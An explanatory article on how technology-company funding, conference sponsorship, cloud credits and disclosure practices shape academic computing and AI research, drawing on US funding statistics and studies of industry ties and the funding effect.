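# How big technology companies shape academic computing research through funding and technical framing

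## Who pays for computing research

Large technology companies fund some of the computing research done at universities, including research on the harms of their own products. Since about 2016, a number of critics, many of them computer scientists, have argued that this support changes the field's research agenda, meaning the questions it works on and the methods it counts as good. Their argument is about framing as well as money. They say that a researcher who treats a social harm as an engineering fault makes it look as though the company could fix it by adjusting its product, with no need for a law. Plenty of people in the field see little to worry about, since companies have funded a lot of sound work and peer reviewers check it like any other.

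"Big Tech" is the usual name for the largest technology companies, but it has no fixed membership. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, chose their list through discussions and a vote among people other than themselves. The fourteen companies are Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. The list includes Element AI, a Canadian start-up, but not Oracle, Netflix, Cisco or Sony. It also omits Anthropic, which was founded the year the paper appeared. Other researchers use different lists, so a percentage for "Big Tech" means little without the list behind it.

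Universities pay computing professors a salary, but professors have to find outside money for most of their research costs. They apply for grants, which typically run for three to five years and are spent mostly on people. In the United States, a doctoral student in computing usually gets tuition and a stipend from the adviser's grants, so a professor who loses a grant may have to stop admitting students, and a student often works on whatever the grant describes. Researchers publish their results mainly at conferences, where a peer-reviewed paper counts for about as much as a journal article does in other sciences, and sometimes more. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, in December 2019, and organisers of conferences that large rely on sponsors as well as registration fees.

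### Where the money comes from

The best figures on who pays for computing research cover the United States. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), an office of the National Science Foundation (NSF), surveys every US university that spends at least $150,000 a year on research. For the 2024 fiscal year, 881 of 925 institutions replied (NCSES, 2025). The amounts below are for computer and information sciences, a category that includes AI, and come from NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

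| Source of funds, fiscal year 2024 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 2,597 | 65.7% |
| Universities' own funds | 857 | 21.7% |
| Business | 188 | 4.8% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 110 | 2.8% |
| All other sources | 108 | 2.7% |
| State and local government | 96 | 2.4% |
| Total | 3,956 | |

"Business" here means any for-profit firm, so Big Tech's recorded share must be smaller. Computing also does not rely on companies more than other subjects do. The business share is 5.4% across all fields and 8.2% in the health sciences.

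The 4.8% undercounts company support, though, because of how NCSES classifies the money. Under the instructions in its *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire*, which match those for 2024, universities report money from a company's charitable foundation as nonprofit funding, gifts earmarked for research as "other sources", and unrestricted gifts as the university's own funds. If companies had supplied every dollar in the nonprofit and "other" categories, which they surely did not, their share would be about 10%. That excludes unrestricted gifts, which nobody can separate from the $857 million that universities report as their own funds. The survey also covers only spending that passes through a university's accounts, so it omits free computing time and the research a professor does as a company employee.

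Even so, Big Tech does not pay for most university computing research in the United States. Critics have a better argument about where the money goes. A few million dollars is tiny compared with the totals in the table, but it could be a large part of the funding for a small field like AI ethics. A professor may also value funding more when it doesn't require a long proposal and an audit.

### The military precedent

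The US Department of Defense is the largest single sponsor of university computing research. In 2024 it paid for $1.15 billion, or 44% of the federal share, compared with $910 million from NSF, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. Defense paid about six times as much as all businesses combined, under the survey's definition. Its funding for university research across all fields rose from $4.9 billion in 2014 to $10.2 billion in 2024, not adjusted for inflation, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures, by federal agency*.

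Outside funders were paying for computing research before computing became an academic discipline. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished in 1945, and in the 1950s the Air Force paid for the computers and software of a continental air-defence network. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He and his successors gave a few universities, including MIT and Stanford, large sums over several years with little paperwork. The work they funded produced much of interactive computing and, in 1969, the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

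Historians mostly agree about the funding but disagree about its effects. In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards argued that many of early computing's goals came from military problems, above all the command and control of forces, and that computers in turn led planners to see the world as a system they could monitor and manage. Paul Forman had made a related argument about physics in 1987, claiming that military patrons had drawn the field towards techniques useful to them while physicists still believed they chose their own problems. Daniel Kevles objected that Forman had no undistorted physics to compare with the real one, since physics was whatever physicists had done with the support they had.

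Kevles's objection applies equally to company funding. Nobody can observe the computing research that different sponsors would have funded, so any claim of distortion has to use a substitute for comparison, such as a neighbouring field, an earlier decade or a group of unfunded researchers.

Military research money was public, and Congress could change its terms. In 1969, the Mansfield Amendment barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct relationship to a military function. Legislators have no such routine control over a company's research gifts. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) nevertheless treats Cold War science as the closest parallel to the tech industry's position today, including in how sponsors dealt with dissenters.

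### How company support reaches a laboratory

"Funding" covers at least eight arrangements, and the company's hold on the research differs a good deal between them.

The unrestricted gift is the form of company funding with the fewest conditions. A company sends money to a university to support a named professor's work, asks for no product in return and takes no rights to the results. The professor can spend the money on students, machines or travel. The company cannot tell the professor what to study or block publication of a paper, but it chooses recipients each year, and professors who want another gift know this without being told.

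Contracts give a sponsor much more control than grants do. Under NCSES's definition, the sponsor of a contract specifies the deliverables and gains the rights to the results, whereas a grant requires only periodic reports. A company that signs a contract therefore sets the research question. Universities commonly insist on keeping the right to publish, and in return give the sponsor a month or two before publication to check the manuscript for trade secrets and patentable ideas. The sponsor can delay a paper this way, but it usually cannot stop publication and has no right to dictate the findings.

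A company that offers a student fellowship pays a doctoral student's stipend directly for a year or more. Google started such a program in 2009. The student's university and adviser still supervise and examine the thesis. The company picks the winners, typically from research proposals, and may also provide an internship or a mentor from its staff. It is choosing among people at the start of their careers, most of whom have not yet settled on a subject.

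Centres are the most expensive form of support. The University of California, Los Angeles, launched a $125 million semiconductor hub in 2026 with Applied Materials, Broadcom, GlobalFoundries, Meta and Synopsys, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026). A company that helps found a centre can set its subject for years and may negotiate a seat on its board, but the university still appoints the professors. The company's influence also depends a good deal on how it pays. It cannot withdraw an endowment it has paid in full, but a centre funded in instalments has to think about the next one. A company can also pay through a public agency. In 2019 Amazon and NSF announced a joint $20 million programme on "fairness in AI". Amazon shared the cost, but NSF chose the projects, so Amazon's influence lay in the choice of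 theme.

Companies gain visibility by sponsoring conferences. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the sponsor pages of NeurIPS and found at least two companies from their list at the highest tier in every year from 2015, and more than five in the most recent years. Google sponsored FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computing systems, in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two of those years. Program committees, not sponsors, select the papers, and FAccT publishes a statement on how it handles sponsorship. But people from the companies also take part as organisers. Abdalla and Abdalla found that all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had at least one organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a company on their list. The exception was a workshop on AI in financial services, which featured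 the heads of AI at four big banks.

A sponsor can also withdraw its funding. The same paper recounts how Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

A professor with a joint post divides the week between a university and a company. The ordinary rules of academic freedom apply to the university work, but in the company job the professor is an employee, and the company can decide which projects go ahead and review papers before release. Abdalla and Abdalla cite press reports of internal Google documents that instructed the company's scientists to "strike a positive tone". Professors in joint posts gain data, machines and a second salary. They also have to keep track of which job a result belongs to, often within one research group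 and sometimes within one paper.

Cloud credits, which give researchers free use of a company's computers or AI models, have grown quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched its AI for Science programme in May 2025, focusing particularly on biology. Its own reviewers pick the projects, and successful applicants could at first get up to $20,000 in credits, according to *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), a University of British Columbia notice to researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic added 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists. Under Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, the verified head of a research group gets a plan and can give members free standard seats or premium seats for $15 a month. These promotional prices last twelve months. By October the company had supported hundreds of projects, and it named 20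 partner foundations, institutions and research groups in *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026).

Unlike cash, credits buy only the giver's product. A chemist with Claude credits can still choose what to study, but Anthropic sets the price, the duration and which models are available. A group that has built its methods around one model has to start paying or rework those methods when the credits end. In most of the fields Anthropic lists (biology, medicine, physics, chemistry, climate science, mathematics), it has little stake in the results beyond wanting AI to prove useful. Giving the same credits to someone studying whether Claude misleads its users would raise more concern about a conflict of interest.

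A company may give researchers access to data without any payment. Only Facebook can show outsiders what its users saw, so it decides who gets access, to which records and for how long. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections and that the company would have no prior control over what they published. Even with such a promise, the company still controls the data.

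All eight arrangements can create a conflict of interest, a situation in which a researcher's finances or career could bias their judgement. A researcher with a conflict of interest can still produce impeccable work, so identifying the conflict is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

### Public money in 2026

The 2024 figures come from the end of a period of growth. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by FY 2023 total, source of funds* shows that university spending on computing research had risen 9.4% in a single year.

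Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026. For 2027, President Trump requested about $4 billion and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. The Senate's draft, released on 12 November, proposes $8.8 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The deadline for a settlement is 11 December (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). Military research funding may shrink too. The administration's request would cut the Pentagon's basic research by $207 million, to $2.144 billion, and its applied research by more than $1 billion (University of Washington, *More Information on the Administration Budget Request*, 2026).

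NSF has not been spending its appropriations in the usual way. The agency withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Nature*, described an earlier stage of this in August. NSF had moved $1 billion into a central account, and an unnamed employee said that most of it was for a new programme in areas such as advanced materials and AI. NSF had also begun paying many grants in full at the outset, which leaves less for new ones. The report projected about 6,100 new awards for the year, 46% below the 2021 to 2024 average and the fewest in more than four decades. NSF replied that it is concentrating on longer and larger grants.

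Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that the total in NSF's research account was the same in 2026 as in 2024, but that funding for the six older research directorates, including computing's, had fallen by 16% overall. Each lost more than 5%, and the social sciences lost the most, at 40%. According to the August report, the social sciences directorate had made 84 new awards so far in the year, about 11% of its normal number, with none in sociology, political science or economics. This may matter more for criticism of Big Tech than the cuts to computing, because those disciplines are best placed to study how a technology affects the people who live with it.

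If federal money for university computing fell by a fifth and businesses paid what they paid in 2024, their recorded share would rise only from 4.8% to about 5.5%. The change would show up in individual laboratories, where a professor who has just lost an NSF grant would find it harder to turn down a gift. Public and private money are also becoming harder to separate. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists a commitment of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science.

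### The criticism since 2016

In 2016 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon, among others, set up the Partnership on AI to study the technology's effects and write down good practice. The next year a watchdog group, the Campaign for Accountability, attacked Google's funding of academics. Google answered that the group took money from Oracle, a rival. (Abdalla and Abdalla enjoy this reply, since it assumes that a sponsor's interests taint the research, which was the group's point about Google.)

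Public opinion of the companies was souring by 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' data. Companies published ethics principles and paid for research on responsible AI. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council, then dissolved it after a scandal over one proposed member. Nonprofit participants in the Partnership on AI complained that they had no power in it and served to make it look legitimate. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left the Partnership in 2020, having seen no sign that it had changed its member companies' attitudes.

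Two works published in 2021 made the complaint more general. *The Grey Hoodie Project* compared Big Tech's support for academics with the tobacco industry's. Whittaker's essay introduced the word "capture", which economists apply to regulators. It means that a body meant to be independent has come to serve the industry it studies or oversees. Later, as the leading AI models became too expensive for any university to train, more of the argument concerned who owns the computers. By November 2026 the argument had reached the student press, where the *Daily Bruin* column urged UCLA researchers who work with AI companies to consider the consequences.

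Over these ten years, critics and defenders have often argued about different claims without distinguishing them. One claim is that companies and researchers have ties, which anyone can check from CVs, acknowledgements and sponsor pages, and which hardly anyone disputes. Another is that these ties change which questions people study or what answers they reach. Evidence for this second claim has to compare research with and without the ties, which is difficult for the reasons Kevles pointed out, but it does not have to show a motive. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that Big Tech means to influence academia, since what historians know of the tobacco companies' intentions came from litigation, but they argue that the incentives warp research either way.

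The remaining claim is that changed research weakens regulation. Supporting it would require tracing a finding, or a way of framing a problem, from the university to the decisions of legislators and regulators. Each claim could be true even if the next one is false. A field could take a lot of company money and still study what it would have studied anyway, or it could change direction entirely without influencing any legislator.

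## How common company ties are, and how often they are disclosed

Companies advertise some of their ties to academic computing, especially conference sponsorship. Abdalla and Abdalla counted only top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, which kept their count low. By the same rule, the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing, had one sponsor from their list of fourteen companies, Alibaba Cloud. Bloomberg and Capital One were also in the top tier, and Meta and Apple were one tier down.

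People at FAccT have argued about sponsorship for years. Young, Katell and Krafft drew on medicine's experience of companies that pay for evaluations of their own products in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022). When the organisers reviewed their sponsorship policy the next year, the documents on file included a letter of concern, a response and a reply to that response (FAccT, 2023). The organisers take company money because it lowers the cost of attending, but they concede that it raises concerns about the conference's independence (Barocas and Hildebrandt, *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, 2023). The podcast Computer Says Maybe later interviewed a participant who had asked at the conference's town hall why FAccT accepts sponsorship from military contractors.

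Finding out which researchers a company has paid takes more work than looking up a conference's sponsors, and the totals vary widely depending on what counts as a tie.

### Professors at four universities

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 professors, the tenure-track research faculty in computer science at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for any grant or award the professors had ever received from the fourteen companies. They also noted which professors worked on AI, and which had published at least one paper on its ethics or social impact between January 2015 and April 2020.

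| Group | Professors | Company-funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 49 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The 52% excludes the 118 professors, 44% of the total, whose websites gave too little information. The true share would be 29% if none of them had company funding and 73% if all of them did. The published figure is probably too high, because a single line about a Google award is enough to count a professor as funded, while counting one as unfunded requires a fairly complete CV. However, Abdalla and Abdalla treated every published CV as complete, which lowers the figure because professors who left an award off were counted as unfunded.

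Professors also count as "company-funded" regardless of the amount they received, so a small gift from twenty years ago counts the same as a new laboratory. Google was the most common funder, with 44 professors, followed by Microsoft with 25 and Amazon with 14.

Abdalla and Abdalla stress that a majority of the ethics researchers had taken company money, but AI researchers in general had done so at the same rate. Outside AI the rate was 44% (29 of 66). The study included the AI group because companies might be paying for AI research whatever its subject, and the matching rates are evidence against the idea that companies had singled out ethics. A professor with a hundred technical papers and one on fairness also counts as an ethics researcher in the study.

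A broader measure adds jobs, internships, consulting and company money received as a student or postdoc. By that measure, 125 of 148 professors (84%) had a tie, as did 32 of the 33 with an ethics paper (97%). The figure for AI researchers, 75 of 85, may be unreliable because the rows for Stanford and Berkeley are identical to those for ethics researchers, and the four universities don't add up to the total. Somebody seems to have pasted in the wrong numbers. Even a summer internship ten years ago counts as a tie, so Mohamed Abdalla's own internship at Google, which he discloses, would count too. He and his co-author worry that repeated, pleasant exposure to the companies' view of ethics makes researchers more likely to adopt it, but they don't suggest that an old stipend consciously biases anyone.

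These findings describe four elite departments around 2020. Abdalla and Abdalla say they don't generalise to other academics, because money and computing power are concentrated at universities like these.

Another often-repeated figure from the same paper, 59%, is based on only 17 pieces. Abdalla and Abdalla searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary published after 2015 on machine learning and fairness, bias, ethics, racism or disparity. They found 68 pieces, of which 51 remained after they removed those by the journals' own journalists, and 17 of these were about AI's effects on society. Ten of the 17 had at least one author who had been financially tied to one of the fourteen companies at some point. One more or one fewer would change the figure by six percentage points. Later papers omit this context. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch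 and Ruas, 2025) describes the 59% as a share of papers in top AI journals, which *Nature* and *Science* are not.

### Papers that acknowledge company money

Counting papers avoids the problem of old internships, because a paper's acknowledgements name whoever funded that work. Gnewuch and Ruas studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the funder names that Scopus, a publication database, extracts from acknowledgements. The ten exclude NeurIPS because their version of Scopus did not cover it. They classed a funder as "industry" if it was neither public nor non-profit, so the figures include companies of any size, although the paper's title refers to Big Tech.

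The share of papers funded by companies rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, public or non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the rest had no recorded funder. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that the share fell after 2020 because companies posted reports on their own websites or preprint servers instead of submitting them to conferences, as OpenAI and Meta did with well-known language models. That may be right, but a drop of two percentage points over two years is weak evidence, and the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

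These percentages are a lower bound on company support. Authors sometimes forget to thank a funder, or choose not to. A professor may not connect an unrestricted gift with any particular paper. Scientists on a company's payroll usually have no grant to acknowledge, so a paper written entirely inside Google can be counted as having no funder. Free computing time and access to data or models may not appear in a list of funding agencies. When Gnewuch and Ruas could not determine what type of organization a funder was, they recorded the paper as unfunded. Because the percentages include all companies, they are not a lower bound on Big Tech's share.

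Counting authors' employers gives much higher numbers than counting acknowledged funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found at least one industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of papers in natural language processing (NLP), and on more than a third of those from 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas found that only 11% of NLP papers from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding. The two studies cover different years and conferences, but the difference in measure probably explains most of the gap. Affiliations are popular with researchers partly because funding statements are patchy. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, a 2023 study of NLP, relies on affiliations for that reason and recommends requiring authors to list every funding source.

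The highest figure combines the two measures and covers only highly cited papers. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* reports that Birhane and colleagues found that, among highly cited papers from top machine learning conferences, nearly 80% of those from 2018 and 2019 had a corporate tie, through either an author's employer or funding. Credible estimates of company involvement in AI research therefore range from 9% to nearly 80%.

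### How company-funded papers fare

Famous papers have more corporate ties partly because company-funded papers attract more citations. The table gives Gnewuch and Ruas's figures.

| Funder acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

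The medians are a better basis for comparison than the more dramatic percentages Gnewuch and Ruas give in their abstract, where they report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with other funders and 2% of those with none. Each percentage is a group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from the five-year period have at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while one with a public or non-profit funder needed 893. The method also produces lower percentages for larger groups. Doubling a group by adding papers just like those already in it would less than double its h5-index, so its percentage would fall.

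Even on the medians, company-funded papers did about twice as well as other funded papers. That doesn't mean the money earned the citations. Companies tend to pick established researchers, and they release tools that half the field then has to cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The overall link between funding type and citations was weak, with a correlation of 0.133. (Gnewuch and Ruas say that this accounts for 13.3% of the variance. One has to square a correlation to get that share, which makes it just under 2%.)

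The paper's results offer little support for the "greater insularity" in its title. The share of company-funded papers' references that went to other company-funded work was two percentage points above the average for the three groups. But the equivalent gap was larger both for papers with public or non-profit funding and for papers with no funder. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references going to company-funded work grew by roughly 40% in all three groups.

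Company-funded papers do cite newer work, but the average difference is three or four months at most. The works they cited were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funders and just over five for papers with none.

### Ties that authors leave out

Journals expect authors to declare recent ties as well as the funding for the paper itself. To find out whether authors do, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 articles on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for each author's ties to four companies that own social platforms: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. They counted funding, employment and joint papers with company employees as ties, and checked every funding and employment tie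 by hand.

They call such a link a *disclosable tie* if it falls within the period covered by the journal's competing-interest rules, which they give as three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. They count a paper as having a tie if at least one author has one, even if the company doesn't own the platform that the paper is about.

By this standard, 49% of the papers had a disclosable tie (the 95% range is 43% to 55%), but only 20% gave any hint of a link to industry anywhere in the text, including the acknowledgements. Company employees were authors on 8% of papers, and 13% declared a competing interest. Authors declared no competing interests on 227 papers, but 42% of these (about 95) had a disclosable tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no clear sign that disclosure was improving over time.

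Of the social media research papers, 49% had at least one author with a company tie, although only 21% of authors had one. The gap is mostly due to papers having several authors. If ties were scattered at random, a paper with four authors would have a 61% chance of including at least one person with a tie. The 49% figure therefore reflects the size of research teams as much as the reach of the companies. Meta had ties to the most authors (14%), followed by Google (8%), Microsoft (6%) and X (1%).

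Support was also very uneven. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author received money from or collaborated with each company. The average was 1.27 company-years and the maximum was 33, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. The Gini coefficient was 0.919, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything. Much of this inequality reflects the large majority of authors with no tie, since the coefficient would be around 0.8 even if the others had shared the support equally. The measure also counts years, not dollars, so a joint paper can count as much as a large grant. Still, a small group had long relationships with companies, and its members were prominent. Authors with three or more of these papers were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. The study does not establish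 whether companies seek out successful researchers or company data helps researchers succeed.

The count almost certainly misses a lot of company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested their method against CVs posted by some of the academics who edited these papers. Public records revealed only 14% of the years in which, according to the CVs, a company had funded an editor. The true share of papers with company ties can't be several times higher, because the count is already at 49%, and many of the missing years probably belong to people already counted for some other reason. According to a summary of *The risks of industry influence in tech research*, a 2025 paper from the same group, Meta has funded more than 1,000 researchers, but only 472 publications in a large open database acknowledge its money.

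Before anyone counted systematically, the evidence on disclosure was anecdotal. Abdalla and Abdalla collected several cases from journalists and campaigners. In one, Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. In another, academics who had published policy views favorable to the industry later received company funding, then published more papers with similar views without disclosing the connection. Such cases show that company-funded research can reach legislators without the funding being disclosed, but not how common non-disclosure is. The 2026 study measured its frequency in papers on one subject, published in seven prestigious journals.

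### Editors and reviewers

The researchers who decide which papers get published can also have company ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers. Of these editors, 34% had a disclosable tie, compared with 21% of authors. They handled 35% of the 167 papers while the tie was recent enough to count. None of those papers mentioned the editor's tie when published, though the editor may have told the journal privately.

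Editors are supposed to step aside when a recent co-author submits a paper. Among papers handled by editors with company ties, 11% (about six papers) came from one of the editor's recent co-authors, compared with none among papers handled by editors without ties. The number is small, and the difference may have more to do with how well connected the editors with ties were than with the companies.

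Reviewers are normally anonymous, but 49 of the papers named some of theirs, 82 people in all. Of these reviewers, 30% had company ties recent enough to declare.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then combined everything into one estimate: 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors or reviewers (the range is 74% to 85%). They start with 194 papers on which an author or editor had a known tie. For the other 101, they assume two anonymous reviewers per paper, each as likely to have a tie as the named ones. That gives each of these papers roughly an even chance of having at least one such reviewer. (Multiplying the stated numbers out produces 83%, slightly above the published estimate but inside its range.)

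Assuming two reviewers per paper is cautious, because many papers have three. Assuming that reviewers who agree to be named resemble those who don't is riskier, because the two groups could easily differ and 82 people is a small sample. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also conclude that at most one paper in five was "independent of industry influence", but they estimated the share of papers with no tie. A reviewer who wrote a paper with a Google employee four years ago may have had no effect on the manuscript, or may have been its harshest critic.

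### Whether a past collaboration should count

That reviewer's case is a good test of the study's approach because collaboration was the most common tie it found, ahead of funding, while employment was fairly rare. If joint papers with company employees shouldn't count as ties, the 49% figure is too high.

The journals' rules do not require authors to disclose past co-authorship with company scientists as clearly as the word "disclosable" suggests. Under the *Competing Interests* policy of *Nature*'s publisher, authors report funding, employment and financial interests from the previous three years, along with non-financial interests such as personal relationships. The policy mentions past co-authorship only as a reason for an editor not to handle a paper. PNAS's policy as of May 2020 required authors to disclose any association that others could reasonably perceive as a competing interest.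 Its four-year limit on collaboration applied to reviewers assessing a colleague's work, not to authors' disclosures. An author could read either policy carefully and honestly decide that an unpaid paper with a Microsoft scientist did not need declaring, for example if the scientist was a former student who took a job there and the paper had nothing to do with social media.

Medical journals ask for broader disclosure. *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires everyone involved in reviewing and publishing a paper to disclose relationships and activities, and authors must disclose more than direct support for the work. There is good reason to apply this standard to social media research in particular, because a researcher who hopes to work with Meta's data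 again has something to lose even if Meta provides no funding.

Authors left out funding as well as collaborations, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found about the same mix of the two among disclosed and undisclosed ties. If authors had thought that collaborations were exempt, the undisclosed ties should have been mostly collaborations and the disclosed ones mostly funding. This partly answers the charge that the study faulted people on a technicality. The 49% is a fair estimate of how many papers involve someone with a recent working relationship with a platform company, but it is too broad to use as a rate of broken rules. Nobody outside the team can recount the papers under a narrower definition, because the team has withheld the data to avoid identifying individuals.

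Their own declaration shows how much a thorough one includes. Two of the four authors had attended a conference where Google or Meta paid for accommodation, and had given a paid talk at Amazon. One was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. Their research centre has received funding and cloud credits from Microsoft.

O'Connor (2026), who co-wrote the study, reports in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* that researchers with company ties have objected to it. She writes that they complained about the comparison with tobacco, called the research polemical and vouched for their friends at Meta, but she lists no objections to the counts.

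Poor disclosure also harms researchers who have nothing to disclose. In October 2026, after internal Meta documents about the psychologist Jonathan Haidt emerged in a lawsuit, the London *Times* ran an article that, as Candice Odgers read it, suggested Meta had paid her and others to criticise his book on teenagers and phones. Odgers, who studies adolescent mental health, replied in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026) that Meta does not fund her research and had never approached her to shape what she says in public. The usual statement of no competing interests would not have protected her, given how often it appears on papers with company ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent authors state more specifically that they have had no funding from, collaboration with or employment by any social media company.

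## How funding can shift a field without anyone giving orders

Sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do. Researchers call this the funding effect, and it is why journals ask authors to declare company money. Researchers know the effect best from medicine, where different sponsors have paid for trials of the same products. Most of their explanations for it assume that the scientists are honest.

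### The funding effect

The standard measurement comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), in which Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The review also looked at side effects, but only four papers covered them, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed.

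Careless trials do not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did as well as others on most of the usual checks for bias, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). However, sponsored studies were less likely than others to draw conclusions that matched their results.

A company can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by choosing what to compare its product with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most of the industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be run honestly, but it can't show that a rival's drug works better.

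Company-funded trials may also favor the company's drug for an innocent reason. Companies drop weak drugs early, so the ones they pay to test may really be better than average. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other under different sponsors. A drug still looked substantially more effective when its maker paid for the trial. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding, according to ScienceBlog. Three trials is a very small sample, but Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509. She found that publication bias was an important part of the explanation. Trials with results unfavorable to the sponsor are less likely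 to be published, so the published record as a whole can mislead even if every trial in it is sound.

The size of the effect varies a lot. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely than others to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. But in nutrition research, *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found only 3.2% more positive findings in industry-funded studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the reverse effect in animal experiments on statins, a class of heart drugs.

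These percentages don't carry over to computing. Many teams test whether one drug beats another, but researchers who study the harms of a social network or a hiring program seldom ask questions similar enough to compare results by sponsor. They do have the same freedom as drug researchers in designing a study. In *The risks of industry influence in tech research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and two co-authors contrast two studies of Facebook. In a 2010 study of users' well-being, the company's researchers accepted a benefit as real if chance alone would produce so strong a result less than 10% of the time. Company researchers and outside academics later studied people who stopped using Facebook before the 2020 US election, and found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump. The probability figure was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% when they adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, so they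 did not treat the fall as significant, although it would have passed the 2010 test.

Comparing the two papers suggests how much a finding can depend on choices that reviewers would accept either way. The comparison is weak evidence that anyone chose a standard to suit the company, because the adjustment was good practice and the papers are more than a decade apart.

### Industrial selection

Money can also bias a field without changing any individual researcher's results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) showed how this could happen if researchers disagree about methods, the field rewards productivity, and a company can choose whom to fund. The company doesn't have to tell researchers what to find, because it can support those who already use methods that suit it. They then publish more, rise in the profession and train the next generation.

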